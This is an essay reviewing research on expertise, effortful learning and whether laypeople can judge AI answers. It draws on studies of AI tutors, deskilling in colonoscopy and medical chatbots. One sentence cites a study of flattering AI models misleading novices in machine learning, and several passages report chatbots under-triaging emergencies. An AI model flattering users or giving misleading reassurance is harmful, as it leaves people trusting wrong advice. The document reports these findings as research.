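The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that expert performance comes mainly from deliberate practice, meaning practice that targets particular weaknesses and provides feedback on them. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) casts doubt on this. Across the 88 studies it pooled, deliberate practice explained 26 per cent of the variation in people's performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in the professions.

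These studies compared people who were already doing the activity, and people who have all been through similar training can't differ much because of it. So the last figure doesn't mean that an untrained person could do a surgeon's job. Ericsson also complained that many of the studies counted practice that wasn't deliberate in his sense. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that more practice reliably makes a better professional.

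The other doubt is more serious, because simple statistical formulas often predict at least as well as experts do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same things, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared 136 such studies. The formulas were clearly better in 63 and the experts in eight, and they did about equally well in the rest.

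Political experts have done no better. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Simple rules, such as assuming that current conditions would continue, beat most of them. Specialists in a region were hardly better at forecasting its affairs than experts in other subjects who followed the news. The experts did beat a group of undergraduates, so knowing something about politics helped, but the years of specialising seem to have added very little.

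### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements saved lives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out why they had such different opinions of experts, and found that they mostly agreed. An expert's intuition is likely to be reliable if it meets two conditions:

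1. The environment is regular enough, so that the signs an expert can observe really do go with the outcomes she is trying to predict.
2. She has had enough practice to learn these regularities, with feedback that tells her quickly and clearly whether she was right.

Chess meets both conditions, since the same patterns lead to the same dangers and an opponent soon punishes a bad move. Long-term political forecasting meets neither very well. Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is accurate, because people can feel equally sure whether or not they have had the chance to learn.

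Feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment like this "wicked" and one that teaches accurate lessons "kind".

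These conditions explain most of the pattern that Bach, in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, draws from this research. Experts consistently outperform novices at judging livestock, playing chess and forecasting the weather, but generally not at picking stocks or in parts of clinical psychiatry. A nurse who suspects that a patient is about to have a heart attack will soon find out, but a psychiatrist who advises against releasing a prisoner may never learn what the prisoner would have done.

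A single profession can contain both kinds of environment. When the physician suspects an underactive thyroid, a blood test shows within days whether she was right. When she decides not to treat the eighty-five-year-old with the borderline test, she sees how that patient gets on but never finds out how the patient would have done with treatment. Her experience has taught her least about cases like this, where judgement is supposed to be most valuable. Ten years of training therefore give us good reason to trust her to recognise an underactive thyroid, but less reason to trust her decisions about when to leave one untreated.

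### Judgement on request

The argument that a store of sentences doesn't contain expertise applies well to handbooks and search engines, but less well to AI models, because they also learn from enormous numbers of examples and pick up patterns that nobody has written down as rules.

As early as 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians' judgements of 861 patients' personality tests and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. The formula was usually slightly more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the signs in the same way every time. The formulas captured a good part of how the clinicians judged from these examples alone, without any clinician having to explain it.

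Collins used the ability to produce well-formed phrases as an example of something people could pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. AI models now have that ability. Collins later argued that people share a kind of tacit knowledge that belongs to society, which lets them do things machines can't (see the review by Taber, 2013). Fluent AI models don't refute that argument, but they show that knowledge can be tacit for every human being and still be available from a machine. In chess, anyone with a phone can get better moves than the world champion would find.

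Medicine is closer to the case of the physician and the layperson. In *From tool to teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), a trial that Rousse and Scapini cite, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who used conventional resources scored 75 per cent on average. Those who worked with an AI model averaged 85 per cent if it gave its opinion first and 82 per cent if it gave its opinion after theirs. The AI model scored 90 per cent by itself, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who worked with it. On these cases, the clinicians' training added nothing measurable to what the AI model could do alone, and AI models have improved since.

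A written case does leave out some of the physician's work. Somebody has already talked to the patient, felt the neck, and decided what to write down. The physics experiments suggest that deciding what matters is a large part of the difference between experts and novices. A layperson who tells an AI model about his tiredness may not mention that he also feels cold, because he doesn't think the two are related. But this defence is weaker than it was for the handbook, since an AI model can ask him about other symptoms.

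So the defender of easy access can give up premise 2 and still have an argument. She can concede that training mainly produces a trained eye, not a stock of facts, and say that people can now get the judgements an expert would make. Premise 3 then becomes a claim about judgements instead of facts, and whether it is true depends on the field. It is plainly true of chess moves, increasingly true of diagnoses from a written case, and still mostly false of finding a swelling in a neck.

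Rousse and Scapini accept that AI models now let novices produce expert-level work, but argue that this makes human judgement more important, because somebody has to check the results. Their main example is Maya, an accountant for a restaurant chain, whose employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in software she had never used. She thought she would have needed two years of courses to become even a beginner. She had ChatGPT write code she couldn't have written herself, and compared the results with her own spreadsheets. She noticed at once when it gave her figures for the whole year instead of the days she had asked about.

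Maya's case supports both sides. She managed without training in programming because she had been trained by fifteen years of restaurant accounting. Someone with neither might have sent the manager the wrong figures. But Rousse and Scapini are relying on a single case, from a consulting job that one of them led, and Maya's expertise was valuable in it mainly because the AI model made mistakes. If the model made fewer, she would have less to catch. Rousse and Scapini say that the expert who directs and checks AI models could be only a transitional figure.

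They also argue that people shouldn't hand over responsibility to a machine, however good it becomes, because someone has to answer for the work and put things right when it fails. That may be a good reason to keep accountants, but it isn't a reason to think the accountant knows more than the machine or that her years of training make her better off as a knower.

A person can't acquire an expert's trained perception just by asking for it. An amateur can ask a chess program what to do after every move and still see 24 separate pieces instead of the five groups an expert sees. After a year of this, he might or might not see the groups himself, depending on whether people can learn to see such patterns from answers that took them no effort to get.

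## Whether learning has to be effortful

Many teachers would say that the chess amateur won't learn to see the groups, because he never has to work anything out. They would have a similar worry about the homeowner if he learned, in small, easy steps, everything an electrician understands. Both worries assume the causal claim, that people in fact need effort to gain understanding and skill. Psychologists have tested versions of that claim for decades. AI models give them a new way to test it, because a learner can now hand nearly all the work to a model.

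### Experiments in which difficulty helps

In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave some students pairs of words to read, such as "rapid" and "fast". Other students saw only "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to supply a word with the same meaning. The students who supplied "fast" later remembered it better than those who had read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies of it in 2007 and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 past about 15 classmates. The usual explanation is that students can't come up with "fast" without thinking about what "rapid" means, and this connects the two words in their memory. Students who read the pair can skip that step.

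Recalling something also helps people remember it later, even if they have already learned it. This is called the testing effect. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students spent four five-minute periods learning a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read the passage in all four periods, about 14 times in total. Another group read it only in the first period, about three times, and spent the other three writing down whatever they could remember, without being told what they had missed. Five minutes later, the first group recalled 83 per cent of the passage and the second group 71 per cent. After a week, the first group recalled 40 per cent and the second group 61 per cent.

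Psychologists agree more about the effect than about its cause. *Does difficulty moderate learning?* (Pyke, Lunau and Javadi, 2024) reviews several explanations. One is that searching for an answer brings related ideas to mind, which later serve as extra cues for it. In an experiment by Shana Carpenter, people found "basket: bread" harder to learn than "toast: bread", but later remembered "bread" better if the cue had been "basket". Someone trying to recall "bread" from "basket" might think of a picnic or a baker. However, in seven experiments, Lehman and Karpicke found that people were no more likely to think of such linking words when recalling than when rereading.

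Robert Bjork's explanation is more general. He and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish how well a memory is stored from how easily it comes to mind now. A hotel guest can recall her room number instantly this week but will have forgotten it in a month, whereas her childhood phone number may be well stored but slow to come to mind. In their theory, recalling something strengthens its storage most when it has become hard to recall. That would explain why people remember more when they spread their study over several days than when they do it all at once, since they have half forgotten the material each time they return to it.

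Bjork calls such obstacles desirable difficulties because they worsen performance during practice but improve what people remember later. They are desirable only if the learner can overcome them. De Lima and colleagues, whose work Pyke and colleagues discuss, expected harder word pairs to benefit more from testing. Instead, people recalled the easier pairs better, apparently because they had rarely recalled the harder ones during practice. Extra practice on the harder pairs produced only a weak trend in the expected direction.

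### Experiments in which difficulty gets in the way

The educational psychologist John Sweller came to doubt the value of struggle after a puzzle experiment that he and two colleagues published in 1982. They asked students to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To get from 31 to 3, for example, a student has to go through 93, 24 and 72. The solution was always to alternate the two moves. Most students solved the puzzles, but few noticed the rule. They chose each move by comparing the number they had with the number they wanted, so they had no reason to look back at the pattern of their moves.

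Sweller went on to develop cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new items in mind at once. They can hold more if they already know patterns that group the items, as chess masters do. Some of the load on a learner comes from the subject itself, because she has to think about several connected things at once. The rest comes from the presentation, as when a diagram is on one page and its labels are on the next. Searching for a solution also takes up mental capacity that a beginner could use to learn how the solution works.

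The theory predicts that beginners will learn more from studying solved problems than from solving the same problems. Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this in 1985 with algebra problems such as making *a* the subject of *c*(*a* + *b*) = *f*. Pupils who studied worked examples spent much less time learning and then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but they did no better on problems of a different form. In 2023, Barbieri and colleagues pooled 55 studies of worked examples in mathematics and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. As learners become more expert, the advantage shrinks and can reverse, since someone who already knows how to solve a problem gains little from reading the solution.

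An AI model can write worked examples too. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), a study of 274 people learning mathematics, those given ChatGPT's help improved by 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those given none.

Pyke and colleagues try to reconcile Bjork and Sweller by looking at how many things a learner has to consider at once. A student can learn the word pair "basket: bread" without thinking about any other pair, so there is room to make the task harder, which may hold her attention. To rearrange an equation, she has to keep all its parts in mind together, and more difficulty could overwhelm her. They therefore recommend adding difficulty when the material is simple or the learner is expert, and removing it when the material is complex and new.

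This advice is sensible, but the division is less neat than it sounds. Tamara van Gog and Sweller argued in 2015 that the testing effect shrinks or disappears with complex material. Karpicke and William Aue replied that many experiments had found the effect with texts whose ideas depend on each other. The learner's task may matter more than the material's complexity. The student recalling a passage about sea otters has already read the answer, whereas the beginner in algebra has to discover one.

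Some research suggests that beginners should try to work out a method themselves before someone teaches it to them. Manu Kapur asks pupils who have never heard of standard deviation to invent a way of measuring which of several footballers scores most consistently from year to year. They usually fail, and then a teacher explains the standard method. In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies that compared problem-solving before teaching with teaching first. Students who tried the problems first did better by 0.36 standard deviations, and by up to 0.58 in studies that closely followed the design principles of what Kapur calls productive failure. For children in the second to fifth grades, teaching first worked better.

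These results conflict with Sweller's less than they seem to. Both groups got the explanation, so the comparison shows that struggling first can help people learn from teaching, not that struggle can replace teaching. A pupil who has tried adding up the differences between one year's goals and the next has some idea of what a good measure must do. When the teacher then squares each year's distance from the average, the pupil can see what problem this solves.

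### How hard learning feels

In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the students who only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it. Similarly, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found in 2019 that students in Harvard physics classes learned more when they worked on problems in groups than when they listened to a polished lecture, but felt that they had learned less.

The same can happen when people work with AI. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 people to write two briefs with an AI model. For the first brief, some participants had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the model wrote a draft. These participants found the work more demanding and the AI less helpful than the others did, but they wrote better briefs. Their second briefs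 were also better, although nobody prompted them to plan, and there was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later.

These findings don't imply that learning has to be unpleasant. *When is Learning "Effortful"?* (Grund, Fries and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a student might mean by saying that a task took effort: it was complex, she found it unpleasant, or she chose to put a lot into it. Unpleasantness can make students give up. Even complexity is a poor guide to how much someone is learning, because a task may be hard only because the student lacks the background for it or the textbook is confusing. A layperson who spends a weekend decoding a badly written manual puts most of her effort into working out what the text means, and less into learning the subject.

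People can also learn better with less effort. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment by Lira and colleagues (2025), in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put less effort into practice than people who practised without it, yet later wrote better letters unaided. They also did better than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. Sweller would expect this result, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI harms learning just by making it easier.

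### What happens when AI does the work

The best-known evidence that AI can harm learning comes from a trial in a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report on nearly a thousand pupils practising mathematics. The trial covered about fifty classes over four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints written by their teachers and avoided giving away solutions, and others had no AI. All of them then took an exam without AI.

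During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and those with the safeguarded version scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI. The safeguards removed most of this harm, but the safeguarded group's gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils with the ordinary chatbot used it as a crutch. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

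Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning on the job. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a difference that Shen and Tamkin put at 17 per cent, and wasn't significantly faster on average. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which the programmers without AI had practised more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves.

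Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What they did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
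| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the bottom row spent the longest on the task and learned the least. The two in the top row let the AI write the code and still got the highest scores, so people may not need to write every line themselves to learn. But two people are far too few to establish that, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have done well anyway.

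Programmers in this experiment used the assistant through a chat window, and some spent several minutes working out what to ask it. Many programmers now use AI agents that write code without needing such questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using them.

AI doesn't always reduce learning, even without safeguards. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and 0.27 higher a week later. They also enjoyed the task more. In this group, 44 per cent used AI to explain difficult ideas and only 16 per cent used it to draft answers. The group spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking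 for information.

These students knew a test was coming and could win money by doing well on it, so they had a reason to learn and not just to finish. The programmers were told to finish as fast as they could. That may explain some of the difference between the two results, though the tasks also differed in many other ways.

Learners may benefit more from knowing how AI help affects their skill than from a reward for using less of it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Between problems, some learners saw messages about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skill. The messages roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer and raised their scores on a later test without AI. Other learners earned ten points for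 a correct answer if they had asked for no more than general guidance, but only one if they had asked for the full answer. There was no evidence that the points changed either result.

### Two trials of AI tutors

Longer trials in schools should show whether any of this matters outside a single session. Two from 2026 had quite different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Teachers agreed to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The feature raised scores by 0.258 standard deviations, counting all pupils in the chosen classes whether or not they used it. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates this gain to more than a year of typical progress and reports that in over 90 per cent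 of conversations pupils were trying to understand something, not just get an answer. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its trial plan in advance.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Low-performing pupils used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, which coached them without giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other pupils have gained from Khan Academy without AI. Few used the tutor much or had a real conversation with it about mathematics. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could learn well from it, but "most students don't use it that way".

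The Tennessee trial shows that withholding answers isn't enough to make pupils think. They can still skip the work, and most of these pupils could avoid the tutor by ignoring a button. In Sierra Leone, a teacher had set aside lessons for using the tool, which probably made it harder to ignore. But the trials also differ in country, length and software. Neither varied how hard the pupils worked while keeping everything else the same, so they are better evidence about how to introduce a tutor than about whether learning needs effort.

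### Losing a skill

The pupils and programmers in these experiments failed to learn something, whereas an expert who relies on AI might lose a skill she already has. People often call both deskilling, but evidence that learners fail to gain a skill isn't evidence that experts lose one.

The most direct evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and looked only at procedures in which doctors didn't use it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 such procedures in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of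 648 in the three months afterwards.

If the software caused this, the doctors had perhaps got used to waiting for the box. In another study, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may just have been busier.

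A separate Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was gone. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. None of these differences was significant. Between the first and last periods, the rate fell for three of the six and rose for the other three.

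Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A bad habit might fade once the software is gone. Another possible reason for the difference is that the software didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

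For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. The gain that remained afterwards almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. So the software helped these doctors find growths while it was on, but there is no clear sign that it taught them to find more on their own. Some of them did fewer than thirty procedures in the last period, so the study could have missed a small lasting benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, did find that doctors who had trained with such software performed better later, but they studied only six doctors and used existing records.

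*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that early studies of AI don't show a lasting decline in people's abilities after they stop using it. The evidence that people can fail to learn a skill when AI does the work is considerably stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. The causal claim is therefore more urgent for a junior doctor than for a physician with ten years of training.

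### What learners have to do themselves

In the experiments where making study easier harmed learning, the learner usually skipped a particular mental operation. The clearest example is recall, which nobody can do for someone else and which rereading a passage 14 times doesn't replace.

Learners also have to connect a new idea with what they already know, and this seems to be true even when they study worked examples. Michelene Chi and colleagues found in 1989 that the physics students who learned most from such examples were those who explained the steps to themselves. The programmers who had the AI write their code and then questioned it may have been doing the same.

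Learners also have to decide what kind of problem they are facing. In a 2007 study, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Students who practised one kind of solid at a time got 89 per cent of the practice problems right, while those who practised them in mixed order got 60 per cent. A week later, the first group got 20 per cent right and the second 63 per cent. The first group had always known which formula to use, so they had never practised choosing one. People who use an AI model that applies the right method to every problem miss the same practice, and much of the difference between the physicists and the students in the falling-block problem was in how they chose a method.

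Finally, learners have to compare their own attempts with the right answer and work out what went wrong. The programmers without AI did this each time their code failed. Someone else can and usually should supply the right answer, but learners need an attempt of their own to compare with it.

Beginners can leave plenty of other work to someone else. They don't have to discover the solution, decode a bad textbook, or remember punctuation rules unrelated to what they are learning. This work can feel as hard as the work they must do themselves, so it's a mistake to judge a course by how tired it makes people.

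It is less clear whether effort itself adds anything once a learner performs the right operations. Tino Endres and Alexander Renkl found in 2015 that the testing effect disappeared when they statistically controlled for the mental effort people reported. This suggests that effort contributes to the effect, but people who search their memories more thoroughly will also report more effort, so the same result would appear if the searching alone produced the benefit and the effort only accompanied it.

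Bjork's theory implies that a hard recall does more good than an easy one, which may seem to favour the ingredient view as well. But in his theory a recall is hard because the memory has become less accessible, and the person need not find it unpleasant or tiring. If Billy, who loves mathematics, and Liz, who would rather be reading her novel, both recall the same half-forgotten formula, the theory doesn't predict that Liz will remember it better because she minded more.

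No experiment here has cleanly separated the mental operations involved in learning from the feeling of effort, so we can't rule out that the feeling itself contributes to learning. The simpler view is that effort is a common but unreliable sign that someone is doing what learning takes. Most people will find it effortful to recall half-forgotten facts and choose between unfamiliar methods, so ten years of medical training without effort is hardly realistic. In that modest sense the causal claim is true, but it gives no reason to make the training harder than those operations already make it.

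The chess amateur could therefore keep his program and change when he looks at it. Kewenig and colleagues mention a study in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI model did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without the model. If he chose a move before checking the program, then tried to work out why it rated another move higher, he would be doing most of what a learner has to do, and he might well enjoy it.

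## Whether people without training can judge the answers they are given

The chess amateur can find out how good his program is by playing its moves and seeing who wins. A woman who asks an AI model about her leg has no such easy test. She writes that her leg is sore and she may have pulled it. She gets advice to rest it, ice it and take ibuprofen, which is reasonable for a pulled muscle. She doesn't mention that one calf is swollen, that she has just taken a long journey, or that she takes hormonal contraception, because she doesn't think any of this is relevant. A physician would ask about all three, since together they suggest a blood clot.

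Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote this case. All three AI models they tried it on gave advice for a strained muscle before asking anything about clots. A critic of easy access could draw a general argument from such cases:

1. To use an answer well, a person has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer, and notice what is missing from a right one.
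2. People get these abilities from training in the field.
3. So access can't replace training, because only trained people can make good use of it.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how flattering AI models mislead novices in machine learning, similarly says that novices struggle to ask good questions, pick out the relevant results and check them. They may not notice that they are struggling, since people who have just searched the internet tend to overrate their own understanding.

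But the argument needs some qualification. People with no medical training have always had to choose doctors, and doctors have to choose electricians without knowing the trade. If judging a source always took training in its subject, all these choices would be guesses.

### The novice and the two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, poses a more exact problem, in which two people who claim to be experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions about the subject that he is willing to rely on, and no time to train. Hardwig had described a novice's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman considers five sources of evidence the novice could have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track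 records.

Suppose two physicians disagree about whether to treat the eighty-five-year-old with a weak heart and a borderline thyroid test, and the patient's son has to choose between them. He can listen to their arguments, but these will consist mostly of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, and the son can't check whether they are true or judge how well they support the conclusion. He may still notice that one physician has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. Having an answer to every objection is presumably even weaker evidence of expertise in an AI model, which can reply fluently to almost anything.

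The son could also count how many other physicians are on each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this helps. Let H be the claim that treatment is best, and let X and Y be two physicians who both believe H. Their agreement should change the odds that the son gives to H by a factor of

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

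where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. Say X would believe H with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The first fraction is then 4, so if the son started at even odds, X's opinion alone should make him 80 per cent confident. If Y is equally good and judges independently, the second fraction is also 4, and the son should be about 94 per cent confident. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the second fraction is 1 and the son should stay at 80 per cent. The same is true if Y follows X only some of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right.

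To count opinions properly, then, the son has to know how the physicians formed them, which is hard for an outsider to find out. Someone who asks three AI models the same question has a similar difficulty, because the models may have learned from much the same text. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general. It might fail, for example, if X's followers are good at recognising reliable physicians, because the fact that they follow X is then itself a reason to trust X.

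Credentials are easier to use, because anyone can check whether a physician has a licence. But a licence shows only that other experts were satisfied with her, so the son also needs a reason to trust them. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's criticism that the mental health profession has less expertise than its many credentials suggest.

Signs of bias take the least knowledge of the subject to recognise. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A reader doesn't need to know any oncology to see why that matters, though the gap may not all be due to bias, since companies may also choose to study their more promising drugs. A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

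Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. If an astronomer predicts a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, people without her training can't tell today whether she is right, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. Similarly, a driver who couldn't diagnose her car's fault can tell that it starts again after the mechanic has worked on it. The mechanic could have tried so many things that luck is an unlikely explanation, especially if he succeeds repeatedly. Novices can then trust people whom successful experts have trained or recommend, so credentials get some support from results that anyone can observe.

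This is a good reply to the claim that people need training in a field to judge answers in it. It doesn't help the son much, because the outcome of a borderline case like this one doesn't show which physician was right. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### Laypeople with a medical chatbot

Goldman's novice hears experts answer the right question. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when laypeople must also ask the questions themselves. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as that of a twenty-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the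 best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Some participants, chosen at random, used one of three AI models. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the best action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the best action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. People without the models did at least as well at choosing an action, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

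The models' knowledge often failed to reach participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out information the model needed. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included none about half the time. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7 per cent were relevant, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

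Some of the errors came from the model. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model advised one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results fit the first premise of the critic's argument well, since participants had trouble both asking good questions and recognising good answers. They are weaker evidence for the second, because no doctors used the models, so the study can't show that medical training would have helped. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were also from 2024, and AI models have become much better since.

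### Knowing what to mention

With newer models, novices can do very well when someone else has written the question. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of the subject. Novices using AI models from 2025 were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had at most half an hour per question, and only ten novices took the written tests, so the exact comparison isn't very reliable. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that only trained people can benefit from access to AI.

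How educated a patient sounds also doesn't seem to affect the accuracy of AI diagnoses much. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) rewrote 400 real hospital cases in six styles, including anxious, dialectal and medically precise ones, without changing the facts. For each of the five strongest models, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points between styles. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got between 97.9 and 99.1 per cent of the diagnoses right in Chinese.

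But every version included when the problem had started, what had set it off, and which important symptoms the patient did not have. Patients rarely volunteer the last of these, so presumably somebody had asked. Without prompting, people give a model less useful information. According to *SymptomAI* (2026), Google's Gemini included the right condition among its five best guesses for 91.5 per cent of a set of tidy written cases, but for only 72.6 per cent of real conversations with laypeople. The real cases may also have been harder in other ways.

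Asking questions is a large part of what physicians do. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A model can do some of this too if it asks questions before it answers. In a small test by Hua and colleagues, the models' first replies included home-care advice in nine of twelve conversations. When the researchers instructed the models to start with the questions most likely to change the assessment of urgency, none of the twelve first replies included such advice.

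This didn't solve the problem completely. In another of their cases, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" without mentioning that she has diabetes and skipped an insulin injection, which could make the vomiting an emergency. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication. Stronger models were available and may ask better questions. The patient no longer has to think of the questions a model asks her, so knowing what to ask is becoming a weaker reason for everyone to train.

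### Noticing that an answer is wrong

A patient who answers every question fully could still get bad advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product directed patients to less urgent care than they needed in 52 per cent of the written cases that were emergencies. Some of these patients had the same complication of diabetes as the woman who thought she had food poisoning. A patient like her who is told she can wait until tomorrow to see someone has no obvious reason to doubt the advice.

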